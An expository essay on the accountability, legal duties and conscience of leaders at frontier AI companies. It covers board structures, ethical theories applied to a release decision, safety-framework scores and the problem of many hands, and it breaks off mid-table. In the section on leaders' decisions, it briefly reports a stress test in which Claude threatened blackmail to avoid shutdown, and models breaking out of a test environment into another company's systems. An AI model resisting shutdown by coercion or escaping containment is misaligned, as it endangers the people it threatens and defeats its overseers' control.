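# Accountability and conscience of leaders in organisations developing transformative technology

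## The leaders of AI companies and what they decide

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their leaders decide how fast the technology advances, what tests it goes through and when the public gets it. In November 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of these companies, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When his interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei replied that no one had (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He gave his discomfort as a reason to regulate the technology.

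Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so companies and their leaders largely had to police themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In February 2026, Rogelberg still found no federal safety rules, although 38 states had adopted transparency and safety measures.

Amodei therefore holds, and continues to use, power that he thinks he should not have. His position raises questions that people have also asked about the builders of nuclear weapons, aircraft and spacecraft: what such leaders are responsible for, how much their conscience can do against pressure from money and competition, and who, if anyone, can hold them to account.

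### Who leads the companies

A leader here is anyone with the authority to start, stop or release a project, including chief executives, chief scientists, senior managers and board members. Most of the cases come from five frontier AI companies, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic with his sister Daniela, who is its president and chairs its board. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. Through a joint company, the seven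 co-founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who analysed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

Sam Altman leads OpenAI. Its commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC, is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In practice, mostly the same people run both bodies. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under this arrangement.

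Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent Alphabet is a conventional listed corporation. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the division as senior vice president since August 2026, when Demis Hassabis, its previous chief executive, became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, is senior to them both.

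Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, another conventional listed corporation, and controls 60.6% of its votes, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*. In October 2026, seven holding companies linked to him approved a new class of non-voting shares by written consent. Meta can sell these shares to pay for AI without weakening his control.

Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, acquired it in February 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his expected share of the votes after the company's June listing at about 82.4%. Fortune (2026) reported that investors complained he could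 lose his posts only by voting against himself.

A company's legal form is a poor guide to who is in charge. Founders hold a majority of the general votes at Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, and also at Meta and SpaceX, which are not.

### The decisions that rest with them

Staff settle most technical questions in these companies. Six kinds of decision tend to reach the leaders.

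1. How fast to develop. Leaders set the pace when they buy computing power, hire, and choose what researchers work on. Anthropic's core plan, on Mowshowitz's reading, is to have AI systems improve their own successors. The company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, and it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

2. What to test, and under what containment, meaning the barriers between a model under test and the outside world. A team at Anthropic checks whether each new version of its model, Claude, could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The barriers matter as much as the tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to its board in September, amid what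 *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an uproar over the company's safety protocols.

3. When to release. A finished model earns nothing while it waits, and a rival may release first. At OpenAI a committee of the Foundation can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, a commitment that Delaware's attorney general secured, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

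4. How much to spend on safety. Researchers and computing time that go into safety are not available for products. About 60 research teams at Anthropic were working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025, CBS News reported. A few months later Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on the company and said that its safety work made the pressure harder to bear.

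5. What to disclose. Anthropic made public in November 2025 that hackers, whom it believed China had backed, had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of scaring legislators with dubious studies so that they would regulate open-source models out of existence. Disclosure can serve a company's interests too, and outsiders may find it hard to tell candour from lobbying.

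6. How to answer a warning. In one of Anthropic's stress tests Claude, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, threatened to expose an employee's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Anthropic made changes, tested again and reported that the blackmail had stopped. Other warnings give leaders less to work with. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". A leader can repair a fault in a model and run the test again. With a letter like Sharma's, the first dispute is over whether anything needs repair.

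These decisions also constrain one another. A chief executive who sets the release date first largely determines how much testing will happen, whatever the safety budget.

### Why they differ from ordinary business decisions

When executives in other industries misjudge a budget or a launch date, the loss falls mostly on owners, staff and customers, who chose to deal with the company. Mistakes at a frontier AI company can harm people who made no such choice. The targets of the spying campaign had no say in the release of Claude. Amodei thinks that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and the people in those jobs have no vote at Anthropic or any other AI company.

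Some of the harm may also be impossible to undo. A company that publishes the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it work) cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker can recall faulty cars. And no company could reverse an epidemic that its model had helped someone start.

The third difference is uncertainty. An insurer can price the risk of a warehouse fire from records of past fires, but a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. Even when an ability is known, its benefits and harms can be hard to weigh. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's testing team, told *60 Minutes* that whatever lets a model help with a biological weapon is usually what lets it help with vaccines. A leader who blocks the weapons work may lose some of the vaccine work too, without good figures for either.

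Each of these features also exists in other industries. Chemical plants endanger their neighbours, and drug makers sell products whose rare side effects nobody yet knows. But a drug maker needs a regulator's approval before it sells anything, and American AI companies needed no comparable federal approval when Amodei spoke. The combination sets these decisions apart, because the company that stands to profit also judges whether to risk harm to outsiders, some of it permanent.

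The case for giving AI leaders special duties depends on how large the dangers are. Some in Silicon Valley call Amodei an alarmist who exaggerates the risks to promote his business. If they are right, a model release looks more like any other product launch, and the case for special duties is weaker. Amodei replies that some of his claims can already be checked and the rest will depend on the future. The criticism is stronger against predictions that humans will lose control of AI than against warnings about misuse by criminals. Anthropic says it has already detected and shut down such misuse, though LeCun disputes part of that evidence too.

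### Boards, fiduciary duty and public benefit corporations

Under company law, a chief executive has legal duties and answers to a board of directors, the group in overall legal charge of the company. The board approves the largest decisions. It also appoints the chief executive and can usually dismiss them, although founders with special shares may be protected from dismissal. Shareholders normally elect the board, but Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation depart from this pattern.

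Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its owners. Care means, roughly, that they inform themselves and think before they decide, and loyalty means that they put the company's interests ahead of their own. Meta's plan for new no-vote shares has led to a dispute over loyalty. Union pension funds and other stockholders have sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, arguing that the plan would let him sell billions of dollars in shares while cementing his control, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. The board says in Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026) that the plan serves the company and its shareholders, and that a committee of independent directors unanimously recommended it.

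Fiduciary duty can also conflict with a director's wider judgement. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis says, they would have breached their duties by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

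A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than the owners' returns. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Transformer reports that OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests at all on safety and security questions.

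Balancing profit against public benefit leaves company leaders a lot of discretion. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and profit is far easier to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI's rule on safety questions looks firmer, but someone still has to decide which questions those are, and nearly all the people who decide this for the Foundation are also directors of the company.

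### Four senses of responsibility

Arguments about whether a leader is "responsible" for something often go wrong because the word has several meanings. An invented case helps separate them. The chief executive of an AI company approves the release of a model, although her head of testing has told her the tests of its hacking abilities are unfinished. A month later, a criminal gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients come to harm.

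People and events are causally responsible for a harm if they helped bring it about. The gang would not have had this model that month without her approval, so her approval is one of the causes. The gang's attack, the engineers' work and the hospital's weak security are others. Being a cause does not in itself make anyone guilty, since even a storm can cause harm.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. Her job was to decide on the release and to make sure that the tests came first. She would have failed in the second duty even if the gang had never existed. The head of testing's duty was to report the gap, and he did.

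People are morally responsible for an act, an omission or its results when it would be justified to praise or blame them for it. That depends on what they knew, what else they could have done and why they acted as they did. The leader who approved the release knew about the gap and could have waited, so blame seems fair. If the head of testing had concealed the gap from her, her approval would still have been a cause of the results, and deciding on the release would still have been her job, but much of the blame would move to him. She might still deserve some if she ought to have asked.

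Legal responsibility is what a court or regulator can enforce, through damages, a fine, a ban or prison. It depends on the law of the place and time. If no statute required the tests, and a court held that the gang's crime broke the causal link between the release and the harm, the leader might not be legally responsible, however strong the moral case. A chief executive who announces after a disaster that she takes full responsibility is usually accepting the responsibility that comes with her role, while her lawyers continue to contest her legal responsibility.

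### Responsibility, accountability and conscience

A person can be responsible in all these senses without anyone ever raising the matter. Accountability, however, is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Explanation without the possibility of consequences is called answerability. Amodei was answerable to Cooper on *60 Minutes*. He replied frankly when asked who had elected him, but Cooper had no power to act on the reply. Musk also owes explanations to SpaceX's other shareholders, but they cannot outvote him.

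Conscience is a person's own judgement of whether their conduct is right, which they feel bound to follow. Amodei's discomfort and Sharma's letter both seem to express this kind of judgement. They worked at the same company but drew different conclusions. Amodei stayed and asked for regulation, while Sharma left.

Conscience can guide leaders where accountability cannot, because it works before a decision is made, in meetings that no outsider attends, and draws on everything the leader knows. Its weakness is that leaders are judging themselves, often among colleagues who share their hopes. Kreps describes echo chambers in Silicon Valley whose members sincerely believe they are working for the good of humanity. The chief executive in the invented case might belong to one. She might believe that the model would prevent more deaths than it caused, and feel no guilt. The hospital's patients would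 still have good reason to want her to explain herself to someone with the power to act.

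## What leaders owe, and to whom

The hospital's patients had no contract with the AI company and no vote in it. Writers on business and technology disagree about whether its chief executive owed them anything beyond what the law required. Five accounts have shaped the debate, and they differ over who has a claim on a leader and what she should do when no rule yet exists.

Suppose a chief executive must decide whether to release a model today or in two weeks. Her staff have finished every safety test except one, which measures whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Earlier models could not, but the new one is more capable, and nobody knows whether it can. No law requires the test, a rival is about to release its own model, and waiting would cost the company about $100 million in profit.

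### Friedman: the owners, within the rules

The economist Milton Friedman gave the narrowest answer in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners and should run the company as they wish. Owners usually want to make as much money as possible while keeping to the law and to "ethical custom". Those who set up a hospital or a school may want something else, and the manager then owes them that instead. By the same reasoning, directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic owe its investors the stated public purpose as well as a return. The essay's title omits these qualifications. Elrick and Thies point out that the title's wording appears nowhere else in Friedman's writings, whereas his full formula, from 1962, requires competition "without deception or fraud".

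Friedman's main premise is that an executive who gives up profit for a social goal is spending other people's money. She takes it from shareholders, customers or staff and decides how to use it. He compared this to a tax, which he thought only elected officials should impose. In his view, an executive who objects to the company's business may refuse to work there, resign or give away her own money, but she does so as a private person.

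Friedman added two practical points that fit frontier AI less well. The first was that executives know how to run a company but not how to cure inflation. But the chief executive in the example knows more about her model's dangers than any legislator, because her own staff ran the tests. He also expected shareholders to dismiss an executive who spent their returns on good causes, but they cannot dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk, who control most of the votes.

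A more serious difficulty is that Friedman relies on rules to protect outsiders, and for a new technology the rules may not exist. For illustration, suppose an early release would earn the owners $100 million but has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that finishing the test would have prevented. The disaster would cost the public $100 billion, and the courts would make the company pay 1% of that. An executive who counts only the owners' money faces an expected loss of *p* × $1 billion, so she releases unless *p* is above 10%. Someone who counted the whole loss would wait once *p* passed 0.1%, leaving aside what users gain from having the model sooner. If *p* is between those two figures, the owners can expect to profit from the release only because other people would bear most of the loss.

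Friedman wrote that people who found politics too slow had failed to persuade a majority and wanted to get by undemocratic means what they could not get by democratic ones. That is a good answer to an executive who wants to fund a cause that voters have considered and rejected, but a poor one when voters have never heard of a risk because only the company knows about it. His defence of markets also counts against him here. He wrote that in an ideal market all cooperation is voluntary and people who do not benefit need not take part, but the victims of an engineered disease would have had no such choice.

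Some rules now exist. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If the company in the example has promised in its framework to finish this test before release, Friedman's executive has to wait. Friedman asked executives to conform to the law, so she may not treat the fine as a business cost. If the company wrote only that it "may" finish the test first, she can go ahead with the release, provided that she does not mislead anyone about the missing test.

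### Freeman: everyone the decision affects

Friedman joined a debate that Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, traces to the early 1930s, when the lawyers Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued in the *Harvard Law Review* over whether managers should serve shareholders alone. R. Edward Freeman (1984), in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*, gave the best-known version of the view that managers should serve others too. He defined a stakeholder as any group or person who can affect, or is affected by, the company's pursuit of its aims.

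Freeman's premise was partly practical. A company needs customers, staff, suppliers and neighbours to put up with it, and managers who ignore them will be surprised by strikes, boycotts and new laws. In later work he and his colleagues put more weight on the moral claim that people are not merely means to a shareholder's return.

In the early-release case, the stakeholders include investors, staff, customers who have planned around the launch, vaccine researchers who could use the model, and anyone an epidemic might reach. These groups want different things. Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood (1997) proposed in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* that managers attend to groups according to their power, the legitimacy of their claim and its urgency. Potential victims of a weapon have a legitimate claim but almost no power over the company. An executive who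 responds to whoever is complaining will hear from customers and investors and overlook the potential victims.

Critics have long held that leaders who owe duties to everyone cannot be held to any of them. Berle told Dodd in 1932 that nobody should give up the shareholder rule until they could offer a clear and reasonably enforceable set of duties to someone else. Michael Jensen argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002) that a manager who must maximise several things at once has no way to choose between them, and can defend almost any decision by naming a group that it helped. The chief executive could release early for the sake of the vaccine researchers, or wait for the sake of the public, and claim to have served her stakeholders either way.

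Robert Phillips, Freeman and Andrew Wicks (2003) replied in *What Stakeholder Theory Is Not* that managers had also abused their position in the name of shareholder value, and that a manager who must answer to more groups has more people to satisfy. The first point is fair, but it does not help the executive choose. The second depends on whether those groups can act when a manager's account is unsatisfactory, and company law gives most of them no way to enforce a claim against directors. Freeman's approach is more useful for finding options than for ranking them. Using it, the executive would ask whether she could give vetted vaccine laboratories access now and delay the general release until the test is finished.

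### Jonas: people who do not yet exist

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought that modern technology had outgrown ethics of this kind. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which he published in German in 1979, opens with the thesis that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat, or has become inseparable from one (reproduced in Gabriel 2018, *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*). Jonas called for an ethics by which people would voluntarily restrain technology's power before it brought disaster on humanity.

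Older moral rules dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, who could complain or retaliate, but people who do not yet exist can do neither. Jonas therefore rejected the idea that duties depend on someone claiming a right. His model was a parent's duty to a newborn, which arises from the child's helplessness. Max Weber had already asked politicians to answer for the foreseeable results of their acts, and Jonas extended this demand to results that nobody can foresee with confidence.

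Jonas proposed that where forecasts conflict and the stakes are high enough, the decision-maker should give the worse forecast more weight than the better one. He called the method behind this rule a "heuristics of fear", meaning the deliberate use of imagined disasters to find out what we value and could lose. The rule rests on a prohibition, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, against ever gambling with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". For Jonas, this holds even when the gamble is meant to improve humanity's future.

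The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made probably the best-known case against precautionary rules of this type in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of disaster, so a rule that forbids risking disaster forbids everything. An AI executive can easily predict bad outcomes from delay, such as patients dying while they wait for a cure or a less careful company taking the lead.

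Jonas allowed that a statesman might stake a nation's whole existence to save it from destruction, but never for the sake of a better future. An executive can appeal to this exception only if they believe that waiting would itself bring catastrophe, and not just a lost advantage. It is hard to argue plausibly that a two-week delay would be catastrophic. If the delay were ten years, those for and against waiting could both forecast terrible outcomes, and the rule would no longer settle much.

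The verdict on the early release also depends on which test is unfinished. An engineered epidemic could conceivably threaten humanity, so Jonas's executive waits, even if she thinks the chance very small. She treats this loss as one that no gain can offset, so she does not use the calculation above, which multiplies probability by harm. If the unfinished test measured skill at credit-card fraud, the prohibition would not apply, and she would weigh harms and benefits as usual.

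Critics also accused Jonas of ecological authoritarianism because he suggested that a tyranny might be better placed than a democracy to impose the sacrifices that survival required. The same worry applies to a chief executive who decides alone what humanity must be protected from, and Friedman would have objected that nobody had elected her.

### Responsible innovation: a duty about how to decide

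Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation*, made that question part of the duty. They defined responsible innovation as looking after the future by managing science and innovation collectively in the present. Their premise is that nobody can predict where a new technology will lead, so innovators owe the public a good process more than a correct forecast. It has four dimensions:

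- Anticipation: asking "what if" early, and considering several possible futures, including unwelcome ones.
- Reflexivity: examining one's own assumptions, motives and commitments.
- Inclusion: bringing in the public and others from outside, early enough to matter.
- Responsiveness: being able to change direction when new knowledge or public values call for it.

Researchers on a British geoengineering project called SPICE wanted to pump water through a long hose held up by a balloon. The trial was harmless, but it would test equipment that might one day spray particles to cool the planet. Before it could go ahead, the research council that funded it set up an independent panel to judge whether the team had considered wider uses and public views as well as immediate safety. The council postponed the trial in 2011. The project's leader cancelled it the following year, citing the lack of rules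 for such experiments and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

A research council can withhold money until a team has answered its questions, but a company funds itself and has rivals. Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, objected that firms profit from knowing things others do not, so they have good commercial reasons to resist openness and shared decisions. This is a serious objection to full public participation. A company can still partly meet the demand for openness and shared decisions by showing its test results to outside specialists in confidence, and by giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a release.

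In the example, the staff have already done some anticipating, because someone foresaw the danger that the test is meant to detect. The early release fails mainly on responsiveness. If the company publishes the model's weights, it will learn the test result too late to act on it. If customers reach the model only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw access, so an early release to a limited group is easier to defend. Reflexivity would also require the executive to ask why she came to think the test unimportant in the same week that a rival announced its launch, and who set a launch date that left too little time for testing.

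### Ethical leadership: what staff learn from the leader

*Ethical Leadership: A Social Learning Perspective* (Michael Brown, Linda Treviño and David Harrison, 2005) focuses on leaders' influence within the organisation. It draws on social learning theory, which holds that people learn how to behave by watching what those with status do, reward and punish. The paper defines an ethical leader as someone who behaves appropriately in their own actions and relationships, and promotes the same behaviour in followers through discussion, discipline and decisions.

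On the Ethical Leadership Scale, employees rate how far they agree with ten statements about their leader, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average is the leader's score. The statements cover whether the leader listens to employees, makes fair decisions, can be trusted, disciplines those who break ethical standards, asks what the right thing to do is when making decisions, and judges success by how people got results as well as by the results. In a series of seven studies, higher scores were associated with greater satisfaction and dedication among staff, and with more willingness to report problems to management. These are associations in survey data, and contented employees may simply rate their bosses more kindly.

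Employees rate the leader, and several of the scale's statements concern how the leader treats them. People outside the company have no part in the rating, and this gap matters for AI companies. The researchers also deliberately left open what counts as appropriate behaviour, because norms differ between workplaces. A chief executive whose staff share her optimism, and perhaps own shares, could score close to 5 while exposing the public to a serious risk. In the scale's defence, its designers set out to describe and predict behaviour at work, not to offer a theory of what companies owe the world. Willingness to report problems is also what a company needs if its head of testing is to speak up.

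The theory therefore does not directly settle whether to release. An executive could hear out the head of testing, explain her own reasons honestly and then release early, and her staff might still rate her highly. But the theory does point to a harm that the other accounts tend to miss. Everyone in the company will see whether an unfinished test can stop a launch. If it cannot, the testers on the next model will know that their objections carry little weight, even if this release turns out to be harmless.

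### Where the duties conflict

Friedman and Jonas disagree most directly. When law and custom are silent, Friedman forbids an executive to spend the owners' $100 million on protecting strangers, while Jonas requires it. An executive who followed Freeman would share Jonas's concern for strangers but weigh it against other claims. If the delay were two years and vaccine researchers could show that it would lead to thousands of deaths, she might release, whereas one who followed Jonas would still refuse unless waiting itself threatened catastrophe.

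Responsible innovation and ethical leadership are also in tension, though less obviously. Stilgoe and his colleagues want outsiders to help shape decisions, even when the person in charge is decent. But when staff trust their leader completely, both they and the leader may see less need for outsiders. Friedman's complaint about executives who act without a mandate applies to both accounts, although consulting the public partly answers it.

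None of the five accounts permits the executive to tell customers that testing is complete. They differ over an early release with the gap in testing openly declared. For a delay of two weeks, the case for waiting seems stronger, because the owners' loss is limited and recoverable, while the possible harm to others may be permanent. Only Friedman's account clearly favours release, and then only if the company has made no binding promise to finish the test. The other accounts agree less as the delay gets longer.

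### Turning duties into scores

Evaluators comparing companies usually cannot survey their staff, so they work largely from documents. In the December 2025 study already mentioned, Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies as they stood that October. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked it. Each criterion could score from 0% to 100%, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

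The governance criteria translate a leader's duties into things a reader can look for in a text: a named executive who owns each risk, a protocol for deciding whether to release, people who can challenge management, and a board committee to oversee the decision. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their release protocols. Only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive risk officer. No company stated a numerical limit on the risk it would impose on society, so an outsider would struggle to show that any release had exceeded the limit.

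Overall scores ran from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic at the top. In a revised text in 2026, Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic at 34% and the median at 18%, but they still assessed the 2025 frameworks. Three of their criteria deal with culture. "Tone from the top" means language that makes clear a strong commitment to managing risk. Risk culture covers things like training and safety drills, and speak-up culture covers whistleblowing procedures. The revised scores were:

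| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

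The tone scores are the same as in the December edition, but the revision lowered Amazon's risk-culture score from 10% and raised OpenAI's speak-up score from 10%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

Tone from the top counts for less than 1% of a company's overall score and measures only wording. xAI scored 50% on it, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". The evidence is a document that the leader's own company wrote for publication, whereas Brown, Treviño and Harrison asked the people who worked for a leader.

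The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer and broader assessment published in July, gives a different picture of xAI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey. They ranked xAI seventh, with a failing grade, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Google DeepMind, which had scored 10% for tone, was in the top three. The panel also judged that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade for governance and accountability, a B, and gave four companies an F.

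These grades also have weaknesses. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, whereas Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for every score. The institute also campaigns on the issue. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when releasing the grades that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The xAI framework that Stelling and colleagues scored and the latest evidence in the index are ten months apart, so the company may have changed in between.

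Written policies are good evidence of what a company has promised and whether it has retreated. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately with the words "we may notify". Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but published a long explanation. Policies also show who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership could accept remaining risks on its own authority. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided.

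Policies are much weaker evidence of what leaders do. xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Meta scored 0% for speak-up culture because its framework didn't mention it. The index's reviewers, who looked beyond the framework, found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. Stelling and colleagues concluded that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a careful company with thin documents from a careless one with thorough documents. In the early-release case, outsiders could read the company's promise to finish the test, but they would need access to its records or staff to find out whether the chief executive had kept it.

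## Responsibility when many people contribute to a decision

Even outsiders who could read every email and test log might find nobody who had clearly broken the company's promise. Perhaps a tester ran out of time, a manager left a caveat out of a summary, and the chief executive signed what reached her. When many people each contribute a little to a result, it is hard to blame any of them for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

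Thompson was writing about governments, though he later applied the idea to oil companies and banks. One of the two common answers he rejected is to blame whoever stands highest in the chain of command. This can punish a leader who could not have prevented the harm, and it can let the guilty escape. Thompson (2014) points out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that political leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. Business leaders use the same formula. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light in 2015, its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, quickly resigned. He accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*, so the public did not learn from his resignation who had done what.

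Thompson objects to blaming everyone equally, or blaming only the organisation, because both ignore differences that matter. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, Dobel (1988) lists several distinctions that Thompson defends: people who fought a policy are less responsible than those who pushed for it, and people with more knowledge or power are more responsible than those with less.

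Thompson prefers to keep judging individuals, but to be more exact about what each is responsible for. Perhaps no one person caused all the damage from an oil spill, he writes in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), but investigators may well find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. He concedes that even after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults combined.

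### What makes a person blameworthy

Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In practice this gives four conditions: contribution, knowledge, control and a reasonable alternative. Suppose three chief executives each approve a model with the same dangerous flaw. Ames asked about the tests, but her staff lied to her. Bell never asked. Cole had told her deputies not to put bad results in writing or send them to her office.

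All three contributed, because the release needed their approval. Contribution is harder to establish when a decision has more support than it needs. If nine directors approve a release by seven votes to two, each of the seven can truthfully say that her vote changed nothing. *Group Responsibility* (Christian List, 2019) describes a test for such cases, under which a person contributed if her act was a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce the result. Five votes make a majority of nine, and each of the seven votes is a necessary part of some set of five, so all seven directors contributed.

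The three executives do differ in whether their ignorance excuses them. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Ames has this excuse if she had no reason to doubt what her staff told her and had not taught them to lie by punishing people who brought bad news. Bell was negligent, even if she could not have foreseen this particular flaw. On Thompson's account, it is enough that she should have known such mistakes were likely, as they are when staff have strong reasons to finish quickly. Cole's ignorance was deliberate. Both Bell's and Cole's cases are called culpable ignorance because their ignorance was their own fault.

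Bell's case is the most disputed. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), the philosopher Gideon Rosen argued that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Cole's order to her deputies was probably such an act. Bell may never have thought that she ought to ask, and on Rosen's view she could then be blameless. That is easier to accept for a private person than for someone who took a job that includes finding out. Thompson would also base the standard for negligence partly on the stakes for society, which would make it demanding for a chief executive in frontier AI.

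Control means the power to bring about a different result. Ames, Bell and Cole could all have stopped the release, but Ames had no reason to do so. Cole lacked the information she needed to use her power, but this does not excuse her, because she had stopped that information from reaching her. Lack of control is a better excuse for junior staff, who may know about a flaw but have no authority to stop a launch.

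The last condition is that the person had a reasonable alternative. Thompson borrows an example from Aristotle, a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. He argues that officials who say "I had no choice" are usually in the captain's position. They did choose, but from a set of options they would not have picked. We should then judge them by the options they realistically had. Even if Bell's lenders would have closed her company unless it released the model that month, she could still have asked about the tests and limited the release to a few customers. Ames had the same options, but given what her staff had told her, neither would have seemed better than going ahead.

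### A release with five contributors

In real companies, one person rarely has all the knowledge needed for a decision. For example, five people might contribute to a company's decision to release a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

| Contributor | Act | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Finds that the model succeeds in 3% of hacking attempts. Notes on page 31 of her report that she had no time to try longer runs. | She reported everything, including the gap. |
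| Team lead | Summarises the report as "3%, below our 5% limit". | The figure is correct, and the company's rule does not mention longer runs. |
| Head of security | Approves the release on condition that a system for detecting misuse is working by launch day. | He relied on the summary and added a safeguard. |
| President | Moves the engineers who are building that system to repair a fault that has cut off paying customers. | Nobody told her that the approval depended on their work. |
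| Chief executive | Signs a one-page form on which every department has put a green mark. | All her experts had approved. |

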